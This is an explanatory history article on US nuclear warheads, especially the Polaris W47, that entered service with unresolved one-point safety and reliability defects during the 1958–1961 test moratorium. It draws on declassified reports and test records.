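# Nuclear warheads fielded with unresolved defects during the 1958–1961 test moratorium

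## What did the United States stop in 1958, and what did it carry on doing?

The United States held no nuclear weapon tests between 31 October 1958 and September 1961. It had voluntarily suspended them while it negotiated a test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain, a suspension known as the moratorium. The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Throughout, American laboratories kept designing nuclear warheads, factories kept building them, and the armed services kept receiving them. Several of these warheads turned out to have serious defects. Some might have produced a nuclear yield (the energy of a nuclear explosion, measured as an equivalent weight of TNT) after a fire or a crash. Others were likely to fail in war or were much weaker than their designers had promised. The best-known case is the W47, the warhead of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris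 missile.

People still disagree about how much of the blame for the defects belongs to the halt in testing, and how much to the arms race or the designers' confidence. The disagreement is hard to understand without knowing how the weapons had changed in the few years before 1958, and what people at the time meant when they called a warhead safe.

### Makers and users

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency created in 1946, ran the programme. Its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which had built the wartime bombs, and its newer Livermore laboratory in California designed the nuclear parts of warheads. A third laboratory, Sandia in Albuquerque, designed the electrical systems that arm and fire a weapon. The Department of Defense and the armed services wrote the military requirements and used the finished weapons.

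This division of labour was a compromise. Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that the quarrel over it had begun to hinder progress by 1952. Two agreements in January 1953 settled who would do what. Neither agreement dealt with safety. The nuclear components stayed out of the weapon in peacetime, so officials considered nuclear safety a wartime matter.

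Both sides later shared responsibility for safety, which competed with other aims. Cold War programmes treated safety as less urgent than getting the most yield from a given weight of warhead, according to an expert panel's report in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

### From removable cores to sealed warheads

An implosion-type fission weapon uses high explosive to squeeze fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) until a chain reaction runs through it. In the bombs of the late 1940s, the fissile core was a separate piece that crews stored apart from the weapon and inserted only when the bomber was on its way. This required highly trained crews, complicated maintenance, and many hours of work before a strike, according to Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report on which Los Alamos and Livermore collaborated. Planners accepted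 these drawbacks because they expected ample warning. In the early 1950s, automatic mechanisms began to insert the core in flight, and preparation time fell to a few hours or less.

While the core was kept out of the weapon, safety hardly depended on the weapon's design. Stevens calls the protection "absolute, not probabilistic", short of a deliberate unauthorised act. In 1957 a crew member aboard a B-36 bomber touched an exposed release cable at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. The bomb fell and its high explosive detonated. Neither this accident nor any other of the period released nuclear energy. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos history, attributes this to the separation of core and explosive and to other mechanical precautions. The protection ended once the crew had assembled the bomb. Later calculations at Los Alamos showed that, for some of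 the early weapons, an accident after assembly would have had a much higher chance of producing a nuclear yield than anyone would accept today.

By the mid-1950s the services wanted weapons they could store with almost no care and fire within minutes, because improved Soviet bombers and missiles had cut warning time. Designers wanted to use scarce fissile material more efficiently. Sealed designs met both needs because the factory put the fissile material permanently inside the high explosive. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Congress, dates the abandonment of separable cores to 1957. The first sealed warhead was the W25, for an air-defence missile. An "emergency capability" version was ready in December 1956, before the full set of electrical components was.

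Boosting came in at almost the same time. A thermonuclear warhead begins with a fission explosion, the primary, which sets off the rest. Early primaries made weapons very large and heavy. A boosted primary contains a little deuterium and tritium, hydrogen isotopes whose fusion releases many neutrons that greatly increase the fission yield. The United States first tested boosting in 1955. It allowed much smaller and lighter warheads, and the country set the payloads of its future ballistic missiles largely on projections of what boosted primaries would be able to do.

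Boosting also removed most of the old safety measures. Thorn and Westervelt explain that mechanical safety measures became much more difficult, in some cases impossible, and conflicted with the demand for smaller, lighter warheads. Whether a crash could cause a nuclear explosion now depended on how the warhead behaved with all its components already in place.

People in the programme saw the danger early. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, visited early in 1957 and reportedly left worried about the W25. A board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee, then reviewed 14 sealed-warhead projects in under two months and made 18 recommendations, some calling for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. Some at Sandia complained of "nit-picking", Stevens writes, but the three laboratories spent a year working out remedies.

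### Safe, reliable, or only one of the two

Designers assumed that an accident would start the detonation of a warhead's high explosive at one point. Specialists agreed to ignore the small chance that it would start at several points at once. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. It is inherently one-point safe if the nuclear design alone achieves this. Mechanical safing uses a separate device that physically prevents a nuclear yield until the arming sequence removes or moves it.

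Under the guidelines in use up to 1961, a nuclear yield was "significant" if it exceeded the energy of four pounds of high explosive. An Army warhead of the early 1950s contained hundreds of pounds of chemical explosive. An accident within the limit could therefore still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium, but the nuclear reaction would add almost nothing to the blast.

The four-pound limit was already current in 1958, but the odds attached to it came later. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department committee that dealt with the AEC, set the standard that the House panel reprinted. If the high explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million, and the warhead had to meet this standard inherently. The Pentagon had set looser requirements for the first sealed weapons. A 1974 review that Stevens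 cites found requirements against accidental nuclear detonation of between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. It would be unfair to hold a 1958 warhead to the 1968 figure.

How a warhead achieved one-point safety also determined what else its designers had to guard against. If the safety was inherent, they only had to prevent electrical arming, because a blow or a fire could at worst set off the explosive at one point. Designers who relied on a mechanical device for safety also had to keep it from moving too early. If it did move early, a one-point detonation might give a nuclear yield even though no electrical signal had reached the detonators.

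Kidder criticizes Walske's preference for inherent safety. He points out that no sealed warhead is inherently safe against near-simultaneous detonations at or near its detonators, which would surely produce a large yield, and that only mechanical safing can prevent this. He concludes that a warhead with a good safing device might be safer than an inherently one-point safe warhead without one, and that the government should reconsider the rule.

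Reliability, a separate property, is the likelihood that a warhead works as specified when used on purpose. Los Alamos at first wanted fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses because it had material for only a few bombs. As material became plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee of weapon scientists relaxed the goal to one in 100. Its members also accepted that nobody could verify such a figure short of war.

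A warhead can be safe without being reliable, and vice versa. If a safing device jams in place, no crash or fire can make the warhead produce a nuclear yield, but it will also be a dud over its target. A warhead that has no safing device and is not inherently one-point safe may work every time a crew fires it, yet a fall from a loading hoist could cause a nuclear explosion. Adding a safing device would make that warhead safer, but it would also add a part that has to work in war.

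### Why only a nuclear test could settle the matter

In 1958 no laboratory could reliably calculate whether a design was one-point safe because, Thorn and Westervelt write, the computers and physical models were too weak. Experiments that used high explosive without fissile material could not settle the question either, since they did not show how fissile material behaved as the explosive compressed it. Laboratories therefore had to run a nuclear test, setting off a device's high explosive at one point and measuring the nuclear yield. The yield was practically nil if the design was safe, but might reach tons of TNT if it was not.

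More than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs that Los Alamos carried out in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests. A bad result could mean further development tests, because a design altered for safety might no longer perform as before. Checking performance also required a full test. The fusion fuel in a boosted device starts to react only after considerable fission yield, so no small experiment could show whether boosting would work. In January 1960 Los Alamos began hydronuclear experiments, small explosive experiments with too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion. These could answer some of the safety questions but gave designers almost no information about yield.

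A single test also cannot show by itself that a warhead is one-point safe. The definition covers every point at which an accident might start the detonation, but a test starts it at only one, so a good result was convincing only if the designers had picked the worst point or if the choice of point made little difference.

### The terms of the halt

In the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that inspectors could police a ban on testing. President Eisenhower responded on 22 August with his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), in which he offered to negotiate. The United States would withhold tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons for one year from the start of talks, unless the Soviet Union tested in the meantime. Under the treaty he had in mind, the suspension could continue year by year if inspection was working and wider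 arms control was progressing. He said that stopping tests was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament or a limitation of armament."

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed a week later to open talks on 31 October but not to a moratorium. Soviet testing had paused in March and resumed on 20 September, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), the US government's detailed history. Both countries hurried through tests that autumn, and the last American series concentrated on one-point safety. The United States fired its final shot on 30 October and halted testing the next day with the series unfinished. The Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November.

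Those last Soviet tests broke the condition in the August offer. Eisenhower said so in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) of 7 November and declared the United States free of any obligation, but he continued the suspension "for the time being". The moratorium was therefore voluntary on the American side from its first week, and either country could drop it.

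The moratorium's limits were also vague. According to Ogle, a senior test scientist at Los Alamos, many testers thought that one-point safety shots, and perhaps even shots with "just a little" yield, might still go ahead. Of the two design laboratories, Livermore, under Edward Teller, fought for any way to resume testing. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, believed that a moratorium or a test ban might benefit the country. He saw little need to be ready to test again at once, because a weapon took four years to get from test to stockpile. By that schedule, the warheads due in 1959 and 1960 should already have been tested.

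On 29 December 1959 the President announced, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), that the voluntary moratorium would expire two days later. The United States would not resume testing without giving notice, and meanwhile it would "continue its active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation." But late in 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, ordered preparations for tests to end from 1 January 1960, and the Air Force centre that had supported them shrank from about 1,000 people to 14 by 1961. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest explosion any country has ever made. President Kennedy ordered American testing to start again that September.

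### Production without tests

Eisenhower's statements did not restrict the factories or the armed services. In May 1959, half a year into the halt, officials from the Pentagon, the AEC and the laboratories discussed new warheads for the Minuteman, Atlas, Titan and Pershing missiles as programmes that would benefit from tests. Meanwhile, production rose to its highest level yet. The numbers stayed secret until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released them in 1993, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Her department, which had inherited the AEC's weapon work, gave a count for each year.

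| Year | Warheads in the stockpile | Built during the year | Retired during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5,543 | 2,232 | 381 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 2,619 | 817 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 7,088 | 2,135 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 7,178 | 838 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 5,162 | 1,571 |

The figures in DOE (1993) add up to 19,428 new warheads from 1959 through 1961, a period that includes the last months of 1961, after testing had resumed. The country had built 9,287 from 1945 through 1958. The new weapons generally had much lower yields than the old ones. Between 1958 and 1961 the stockpile tripled in number while its total yield fell from about 17,300 megatons to about 10,900, so the average yield per warhead dropped from more than two megatons to about half a megaton.

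The totals do not separate designs that had passed every test before October 1958 from designs that had not. Thorn and Westervelt state that the United States went ahead with producing and deploying some designs that the laboratories only believed to be safe. The Polaris warhead was still in development when testing stopped, and the Navy did not change its date for it.

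## Why was the Polaris warhead's delivery date kept when testing stopped?

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the Secretary of Defense asked for the first Polaris warheads by October 1960. At the time, the laboratories still expected to test in 1959 and 1960. When Eisenhower stopped the tests, he told the laboratories to keep up their pace, and nobody seems to have proposed delaying the Polaris warhead. The first Polaris submarine, the USS George Washington, left on patrol on 15 November 1960, two years into the moratorium.

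### The offer at Woods Hole

In the mid-1950s Eisenhower was prepared to pay for four ballistic missiles. The Air Force had three and the Army had the fourth, Jupiter, so the Navy had to adapt it for use at sea. Jupiter's liquid fuel was dangerous to handle on a ship. The Navy sketched a solid-fuel version instead, but it was enormous, and the Navy did not expect to put ballistic missiles on submarines before 1965. A lighter warhead would ease most of these problems, because a small cut in warhead weight allows a much larger cut in fuel.

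On 18 July 1956 Edward Teller spoke at Project Nobska, a Navy-sponsored study of anti-submarine warfare at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. He argued that warheads would soon fit inside torpedoes, and that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. Asked whether this applied to the Navy's ballistic missile, Teller answered, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* acknowledges that he had publicly committed the laboratory to a warhead "well beyond proven capability". Harold Brown, who was responsible for the warhead's second stage, was less than optimistic, but he and his colleagues set to work.

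The offer had some basis. A few days earlier Herbert York, Livermore's director, had told the AEC that his laboratory was on the verge of developing a small, light hydrogen bomb. York was relying on two ideas that had shown promise in the latest Nevada tests, as the historian Gregg Herken records in the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. But Livermore had not yet built such a warhead, and J. Carson Mark, a Los Alamos scientist at the meeting, doubted the forecast. He thought the Navy could expect about half a megaton in the time available. The Navy realised that either yield would be plenty, according to *NWAS Polaris Part 1*, a history of the missile on the blog Naval Gazing.

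The Navy was therefore relying more on the warhead's low weight than on the one-megaton yield Teller had predicted. It could accept half that yield, but a heavier warhead would be hard to accommodate because the missile and submarine would be designed around a light one. Low weight also made safety harder to achieve.

A more powerful solid fuel became available at about the same time, and the Navy decided to leave the Jupiter missile program. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the Navy's missile office, told the Secretary of Defense in November 1956 that a small missile of the Navy's own would save half a billion dollars. By 8 December the Department of Defense had approved Polaris.

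### The second laboratory

Teller had reasons to promise more than Mark did. He and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had persuaded Congress to create Livermore because Teller thought Los Alamos was not committed enough to the hydrogen bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos resented the new laboratory from the start, according to Washington Monthly.

In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, the political scientist Sybil Francis (1995) explains why Los Alamos and Livermore designed weapons so differently despite having essentially the same mission. She attributes the difference to outside pressures: the services' demand for weapons, support in Congress for competition, an informal rule against duplicating work, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". The rule against duplication matters most for Polaris. Livermore could not expect to win work by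 offering a slightly better version of what Los Alamos already made, so it had a strong incentive to offer something that Los Alamos would not. In a press article reposted by Philosophy of Science Portal as *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), Francis said that Livermore was less conservative in its designs and took on riskier projects.

Livermore also had to make up for a poor start. Its first nuclear experiments failed, and Germain (1991) writes in *A Brief History of Early LLNL Attempts of Small Weapons Program* that the feeling there by the time of the 1955 tests was "do or die". Those tests went well, and orders followed. Livermore's magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, lists a share in the warhead for the Navy's Regulus II missile in 1955, an Army demolition charge and the warhead for the Navy's Terrier missile in 1956, and the Polaris warhead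 in 1957.

Los Alamos hardly competed for Polaris. It sent only token representation to the joint feasibility study that followed the programme's approval, while Livermore took part enthusiastically and received the assignment in August 1957. Los Alamos's director, Norris Bradbury, disliked that the services now dictated the size, weight and yield of warheads. In January 1958 he complained to Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, director of the AEC's Division of Military Application, that Los Alamos might become "a factory for making atomic bombs in whatever size or shape" the customer wanted.

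Rivalry between the services had a similar effect. The Air Force was well ahead with its own intermediate-range missile, Thor, and had criticized the Navy's plans to fuel rockets at sea as slow and dangerous. Because copying Thor two years late would not win support, the Navy needed a missile that the Air Force did not have, and that missile depended on Livermore's warhead. Competition therefore explains much about why the promise was so ambitious, but less about the delivery date, which changed because of events outside the United States.

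### From 1965 to 1960

When Livermore received its assignment, the first missiles were due in 1963 and the full force in 1965. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. The Pentagon worried more about the second, which removed any doubt that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to carry hydrogen bombs between continents. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned Eisenhower that the United States lagged in rocketry and was in "a period of grave national emergency". Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist.

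Officials asked Livermore whether it could deliver the Polaris warhead several years earlier. After tests in Nevada supported the laboratory's design, the Secretary of Defense formally requested the first warheads by October 1960. This schedule was very tight for the time. Bradbury estimated four years from test to stockpile, but Livermore was still waiting to test the Polaris warhead in the Pacific in the summer of 1958, little more than two years before the delivery date.

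The schedule allowed for later tests, however. Ogle writes that at the beginning of 1958 the AEC expected five test operations, including a full-scale Nevada series in the spring of 1959 and a Pacific series in 1960. Until the moratorium stopped testing, Livermore could expect to change the design if the 1958 tests revealed a fault in the warhead, and to test it again before the first submarine sailed.

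A failure in the Pacific tests might still have moved the date, as might a decision by the Secretary of Defense or the President to accept a later patrol. Cancelling the Pacific series would have been worse for Livermore than either, and Teller worked hard to prevent it. In February 1958 he and Albert Latter, a physicist who advised the laboratory, argued for testing in *Life* magazine. He also asked the widow of Mark Mills, a Livermore colleague, to write to Eisenhower in her husband's memory, urging him to complete the series. She also agreed to a newspaper interview but turned down a television appearance as "undignified".

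Eisenhower let the series run. On 23 July Teller told Starbird that everyone at Livermore was "extremely happy" with two of the shots. Carl Haussmann, one of the Polaris warhead's designers, remembered that Teller was delighted at the news, and that Edwin Land, a visiting member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, told the designers they clearly did not know what they were doing.

### What the March 1958 report counted as a loss

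In January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study of what each side would lose from a test halt and whether anyone could police it. A panel under Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, delivered its report to James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, on 27 March. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958) includes the signatures of Brown and York, who had worked on Livermore's light warhead, and Mark, who had doubted Teller's forecast at Woods Hole.

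The panel expected that by the end of 1958 the United States would have tested designs in every weight class and would be close to the limit of what was possible in heavy warheads. It was less confident about light two-stage warheads. The *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the text of the study published by the U.S. State Department, gives Polaris as its first example of a weapon for which "further very significant improvements may be required" that only testing could provide. The panel thought small or concealed tests would not be enough, since a proper test of such a warhead would probably have to release a substantial part of its full yield, perhaps a quarter.

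The panel expected the country to have usable warheads for the missiles due early. For most of the later ones, it expected designers to be able to produce a warhead "of some yield", which more tests could improve substantially. The United States needed light warheads more than the Soviet Union did, partly because its submarine missiles had to fly twice as far to cover comparable targets.

All of these losses concern yield, weight and the efficient use of fissile material. The declassified text does not discuss one-point safety or the risk that a warhead already in production would be unreliable, though the panel may have raised these matters in the parts of the report that remain secret. Herken writes in *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that the Polaris warhead's radical design made it especially susceptible to accidental detonation, and cites a letter that Starbird sent to Mills and others on 25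 March 1958. Starbird signed Bethe's report two days later. If the letter dealt with the danger, Starbird, the AEC's senior officer for weapons, knew of it before the President received the panel's advice.

The panel could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily. Killian wrote in his covering letter that a full answer would need Department of Defense studies that were not yet available, and that the panel had not considered whether to stop testing.

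### Why Eisenhower accepted the cost

The main opponents of a halt were Teller and Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman until the summer of 1958. Herbert Loper, the Secretary of Defense's assistant for atomic energy, also opposed it. Herken describes him as strongly dissenting from Bethe's report, but the accompanying letter records that every member, including Loper, agreed. He may have accepted the technical findings but rejected how others used them.

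Supporters of a halt did not deny that the development of light warheads would suffer, but they argued that the United States was ahead and that further testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told Eisenhower by 1956 that American weapons were superior, and the President concluded that the country could accept a test ban. After Sputnik, Rabi added that Soviet hydrogen bombs lacked a feature that American ones had, and that Soviet scientists would surely discover it if they went on testing. In the spring of 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee agreed that a halt would leave the United States with "a position of technical advantage for a few years" that it would otherwise lose.

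Bethe's panel had supplied evidence for this argument too. It expected unlimited testing to eventually give both countries comparable capability in every weight class. Bethe recalled that when he briefed senior officials and generals, most of them listened in "stony silence". Only John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, who was fundamentally in favour of a ban, asked questions.

Eisenhower was also less impressed by high yields than some of his advisers. In August 1957 he reminded Strauss that a 40-megaton bomb would do only about half again as much damage as a 10-megaton one, because damage grew roughly with the cube root of yield. By that rule, a half-megaton Polaris warhead would do about four-fifths as much damage as the one-megaton warhead Teller had promised. Eisenhower could therefore accept some loss of yield in exchange for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

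He had much less reason to think the halt might leave him with an unsafe or unreliable warhead. The AEC's advice was reassuring. On 11 July 1958 its acting chairman, the chemist Willard Libby, suggested to the laboratories that they could usefully spend 18 months or two years studying the results of the 1957 and 1958 tests. Libby expected that once they fully understood those results, they could materially improve their designs without further testing.

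Eisenhower also instructed the laboratories to continue weapons development. On 22 August, the day he announced the suspension, he wrote to Teller that it must continue "with no less urgency than in the past", and he sent similar letters to Bradbury and the head of Sandia. In October John McCone, Strauss's successor, asked the laboratories for their plans. Teller's plans included turning "already proven" designs into finished weapons.

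The laboratories also had some hope that safety tests would continue. On 4 September Starbird agreed with Teller that one-point shots were not really weapon tests, though they would still need the President's approval. Starbird later told both laboratories that American negotiators would seek permission for safety tests with yields of up to ten tons. Bradbury objected that any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium, and that an observer could not tell a safety test from any other explosion.

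### Thirty-seven shots in seven weeks

Well before the moratorium, the Atomic Energy Commission had planned a small autumn series in Nevada with up to ten one-point safety tests. A Los Alamos safety shot in December 1957, Coulomb-C, had shown the need for them when it yielded 500 tons and dropped detectable fallout on Los Angeles. The laboratories then spent the spring and summer of 1958 on their Pacific series, which consisted of 34 nuclear tests and one safety test, according to the commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958).

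Ogle dates Eisenhower's approval of the Nevada series to June, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* (2022) describes him as resisting until late August. Either way, his announcement of 22 August changed the series. Starbird telephoned the laboratories to ask what they could fire before 31 October and had their answers the same day. He told them to fire as many relevant shots as they could, postponing research, development and production where necessary.

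The President approved 15 nuclear tests, one more in reserve and 10 to 12 safety tests. The laboratories fired more than that, with the Defense Nuclear Agency counting 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments between 12 September and 30 October. Safety was the largest single concern of the series but accounted for only about half the shots.

Ogle calls the test series "a wild operation". The laboratories fired in tunnels, from towers and from balloons, changed their plans continually and sometimes used each other's sites to save time. The safety results were mixed. Three safety tests took place in tunnels to study the safety of underground detonations, and two of them leaked radioactive material to the surface. Los Alamos considers the safety tests designed to give no yield more successful, and names three, San Juan, Oberon and Ganymede, that had no measurable yield. The other 15 were not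 necessarily failures, since a device could give a tiny yield and still meet the four-pound limit. But Livermore had reportedly not solved the Polaris warhead's safety problem when testing stopped. American officials had already given their British counterparts blueprints of the warhead in mid-September, when the series had barely begun.

The last shot, Adams, was due on the afternoon of 30 October. The weather was unsuitable, and Starbird approved a new time of 11.30 that night. Then the weather changed again and the test was delayed until two in the morning, a few hours before talks with the Soviet Union were to open in Geneva. Starbird consulted the State Department and cancelled the shot, and the AEC's commissioners unanimously supported him. He told them there would always be a question as to whether he should have fired it.

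The deadline also prevented a test of the W38, a warhead for intercontinental missiles, though weather played no part. In August Los Alamos had offered to test it in the Pacific by 10 October. Eisenhower approved the Nevada series on 28 August but refused any more Pacific shots. The W38 later passed to Livermore, entered the stockpile in 1961–62 and remained there until 1965. It was never tested.

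The rush to test before the deadline probably did harm, because the laboratories had so little time to learn from one shot before firing the next. Libby had already complained in June, during the Pacific series, that some disappointing results came from failing to study earlier data properly, and the pace in Nevada was faster. On 28 October, Starbird asked for plans to continue testing past the deadline in case the Soviet Union did. Bradbury, close to rebellion, replied that it was time to stop for a while and survey the situation.

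Yet the deadline also led the laboratories to carry out more safety tests than they had planned. They fired 18 in seven weeks, after only one in the whole Pacific series. Without a moratorium they would probably have fired fewer that autumn and left the rest for 1959. The greater loss was the chance to test again after a failure. A laboratory that found an unwanted yield in October 1958 could alter the device but might not have time to test the altered version. Livermore still had two years before the Polaris warhead was due, but it had no date for testing a repair.

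## What was wrong with the Polaris warhead, and how did its safety device fail?

Livermore learned in October 1958 that the primary it had planned for the W47, the Polaris warhead, was not one-point safe. The Navy wanted the warhead in two years, and the laboratory had less than three weeks of testing left. It redesigned the primary but ran out of time to test the new version, so it fitted a mechanical safing device instead. Inspectors later found that the device had corroded and that many Polaris warheads would probably have failed to explode in a war.

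### The October tests

The first clear failure came on 14 October, in a shot called Neptune. In a Nevada tunnel, Livermore detonated the high explosive of a W47 device at a single point. The nuclear yield was 115 tons of TNT, according to *Operation Hardtack II*, Wikipedia's article on that autumn's test series, while the accepted limit was four pounds. An accident of that size aboard a submarine in port would have destroyed the vessel and spread fallout over the harbour. Three days later a second safety shot, Vesta, yielded 24 tons.

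Popular histories of the W47 often mention a failed safety test of about 100 tons just before the moratorium. This test was Neptune, and its yield was more exactly 115 tons.

Wikipedia connects nine shots with the W47, including Neptune and Vesta, but puts a question mark against five of the nine. The table gives dates in Greenwich time and omits Mercury, a September shot with conflicting labels. A "fizzle" is a test that yields far less than its designers expected.

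| Date (1958) | Shot | Purpose | Nuclear yield | Result | Link to the W47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Neptune | One-point safety | 115 tons | Failed | Stated |
| 17 October | Vesta | One-point safety | 24 tons | Failed | Stated |
| 22 October | Wrangell | Full yield | 115 tons | Fizzled | Uncertain |
| 22 October | Oberon | One-point safety | None | Passed | Uncertain |
| 22 October | Rushmore | Low yield | 188 tons | Fizzled | Uncertain |
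| 26 October | Sanford | Full yield | 4,900 tons | Succeeded | Uncertain |
| 29 October | Evans | Full yield | 55 tons | Fizzled | Uncertain |
| 30 October | Blanca | Alternative primary | 22,000 tons | Succeeded | Stated |
| 30 October | Titania | One-point safety | 0.2 tons | Declared safe | Stated |

Livermore was evidently trying more than one version of the primary at once, and had only days to learn from each shot. Neptune and Titania used similar devices, but Neptune yielded 115 tons and Titania 0.2 tons. Livermore may have altered the device between the shots or set off the explosive at a different point. Even Titania's yield was about a hundred times the four-pound limit, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict that the device was safe.

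Oberon and Sanford look more promising. Wikipedia describes their devices as similar, and one gave no yield in a safety shot while the other worked when Livermore fired it normally. But their connection with Polaris is uncertain, and one safe result from detonation at one point could not prove a design safe. Miller, Brown and Alonso, who all held senior posts in Livermore's weapons programme, state in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987) that the laboratory was unable to make the W47 inherently one-point safe before the moratorium.

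Adams was the last chance to test the primary that Livermore had hurriedly redesigned after the earlier failures, but General Starbird cancelled the shot when bad weather pushed it past the deadline. This explains his unease when he told the commissioners that people would always question the decision. In the declassified text, a deletion immediately follows his mention of the shot's importance.

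Even a successful Adams test would not have shown that the Polaris warhead's redesigned primary was safe, so a few hours of bad weather do not fully explain why the warhead was left unsafe. Wikipedia classes Adams as a weapons development test, which would have shown whether the primary still gave a proper yield. Livermore would also have needed at least one safety shot of the new version, and probably several. If Adams had fizzled, as Wrangell and Evans had, the laboratory would have been no better off.

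### A device in place of a design

Livermore therefore kept a primary that was not safe by itself and added a mechanical safing device, which blocked a nuclear yield until arming.

Miller and colleagues stress that this idea was not new. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and some still did in 1987. They write that the W47's designers had "every confidence that the weapon would meet its intended mission." Miller and both colleagues worked for the laboratory that had designed the warhead and were arguing to Congress that nuclear testing was necessary, so they had reason to present the choice as a sound one that the moratorium had forced. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to one of the test ban's critics, argues that the W47 was not tested enough before it entered the stockpile.

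Choosing a mechanical safety device was still reasonable in 1958. The moratorium banned nuclear explosions, but engineers could still build the device, run it repeatedly, and check that it moved after being shaken, heated and cooled. Only nuclear tests could have settled whether an inherently safe primary was safe.

However, bench tests of a new mechanism show little about how it will behave after several years inside a warhead. Livermore turned to mechanical safing for the W47 after October 1958, and the Navy wanted warheads by October 1960, so no W47 safing device could have been much more than a year or two old when the first submarine sailed. Engineers can try to age a device artificially, but they have to guess which processes matter.

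Mechanical safing also brought the risk that the safing device would move too early. Sandia Corporation was still working out the consequences in October 1961, when Polaris submarines had been on patrol for almost a year. Weapon designers already required at least two independent signals before a warhead could arm electrically. Sandia's engineers wrote that the same rule would have to cover the safing device in weapons that relied on mechanical safing.

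They thought careful design might make a weapon very safe with a negligible effect on its other qualities, and might even make it acceptable to keep more weapons ready to fire. The W47 supports the second point, since it is hard to see how the Navy could have justified keeping 16 such warheads in a submarine with a crew of about a hundred without the safety device. But in this case the device's effect on the weapon's other qualities was not negligible.

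### What Bradbury had told Senator Anderson

By the end of 1959 some people outside the laboratories had heard that the Polaris warhead might have a problem. The voluntary moratorium was due to expire on 31 December, and officials in Washington were arguing about what should follow it. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He wanted the AEC to be able to test a number of devices as soon as the new year began or the moratorium ended.

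Anderson cited the Polaris warhead as an example, saying he understood from Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that it needed further testing before it would be safe to stockpile. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, raised this with Bradbury and reported to his fellow commissioners on 11 December. Bradbury had told him that Anderson was not accurately reflecting his views, and that he had not meant the warhead was too unsafe to stockpile.

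Bradbury rejected the conclusion that the AEC should keep the warhead out of the stockpile, but McCone did not report him as saying that it needed no more tests. Bradbury could easily have accepted the warhead and still wanted more tests. A Los Alamos scientist who knew that the primary was not inherently safe would naturally want to test it further, but could still think the warhead acceptable as long as the safing device worked.

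The exchange reached the commissioners at third hand, through men who each had something at stake. Anderson wanted preparations for testing, so an alarming example was useful to him. Bradbury ran the rival laboratory and may have been reluctant to condemn a Livermore weapon on the record, whatever he had told Anderson in private. McCone was responsible for the warhead's delivery. Their exchange is weak evidence that the W47 was dangerous, but it shows that the AEC's chairman had discussed doubts about its safety with the head of a weapons laboratory 11 months before the first patrol.

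The argument was also entirely about accidents, and nobody in it seems to have asked whether the W47 would explode when the Navy wanted it to. That turned out to be the more serious problem. The AEC went ahead with production, and the United States held no nuclear tests for another 20 months.

### The first warheads at sea

When the USS George Washington left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960, it carried 16 missiles, each with one W47.

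Accounts of the warhead often say that factories built 300 early units between April and June 1960, and that officials withdrew all of them that June because of doubts about their reliability. Chuck Hansen, a writer who spent years collecting declassified documents on American warheads, is a plausible source for the number, but accounts that repeat it tend not to give a reference, so it is not established.

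The figure is possible. The Department of Energy's annual count shows 838 warheads leaving the stockpile in 1960, enough to include 300 from Polaris, although the count does not separate the types. The early units were also designated EC-47. "EC" stood for "emergency capability", the label the AEC had used for the hurried first version of the W25. Replacing such units after a few months might have been the plan from the start. If so, their withdrawal would be much weaker evidence of defects in the W47 than it seems.

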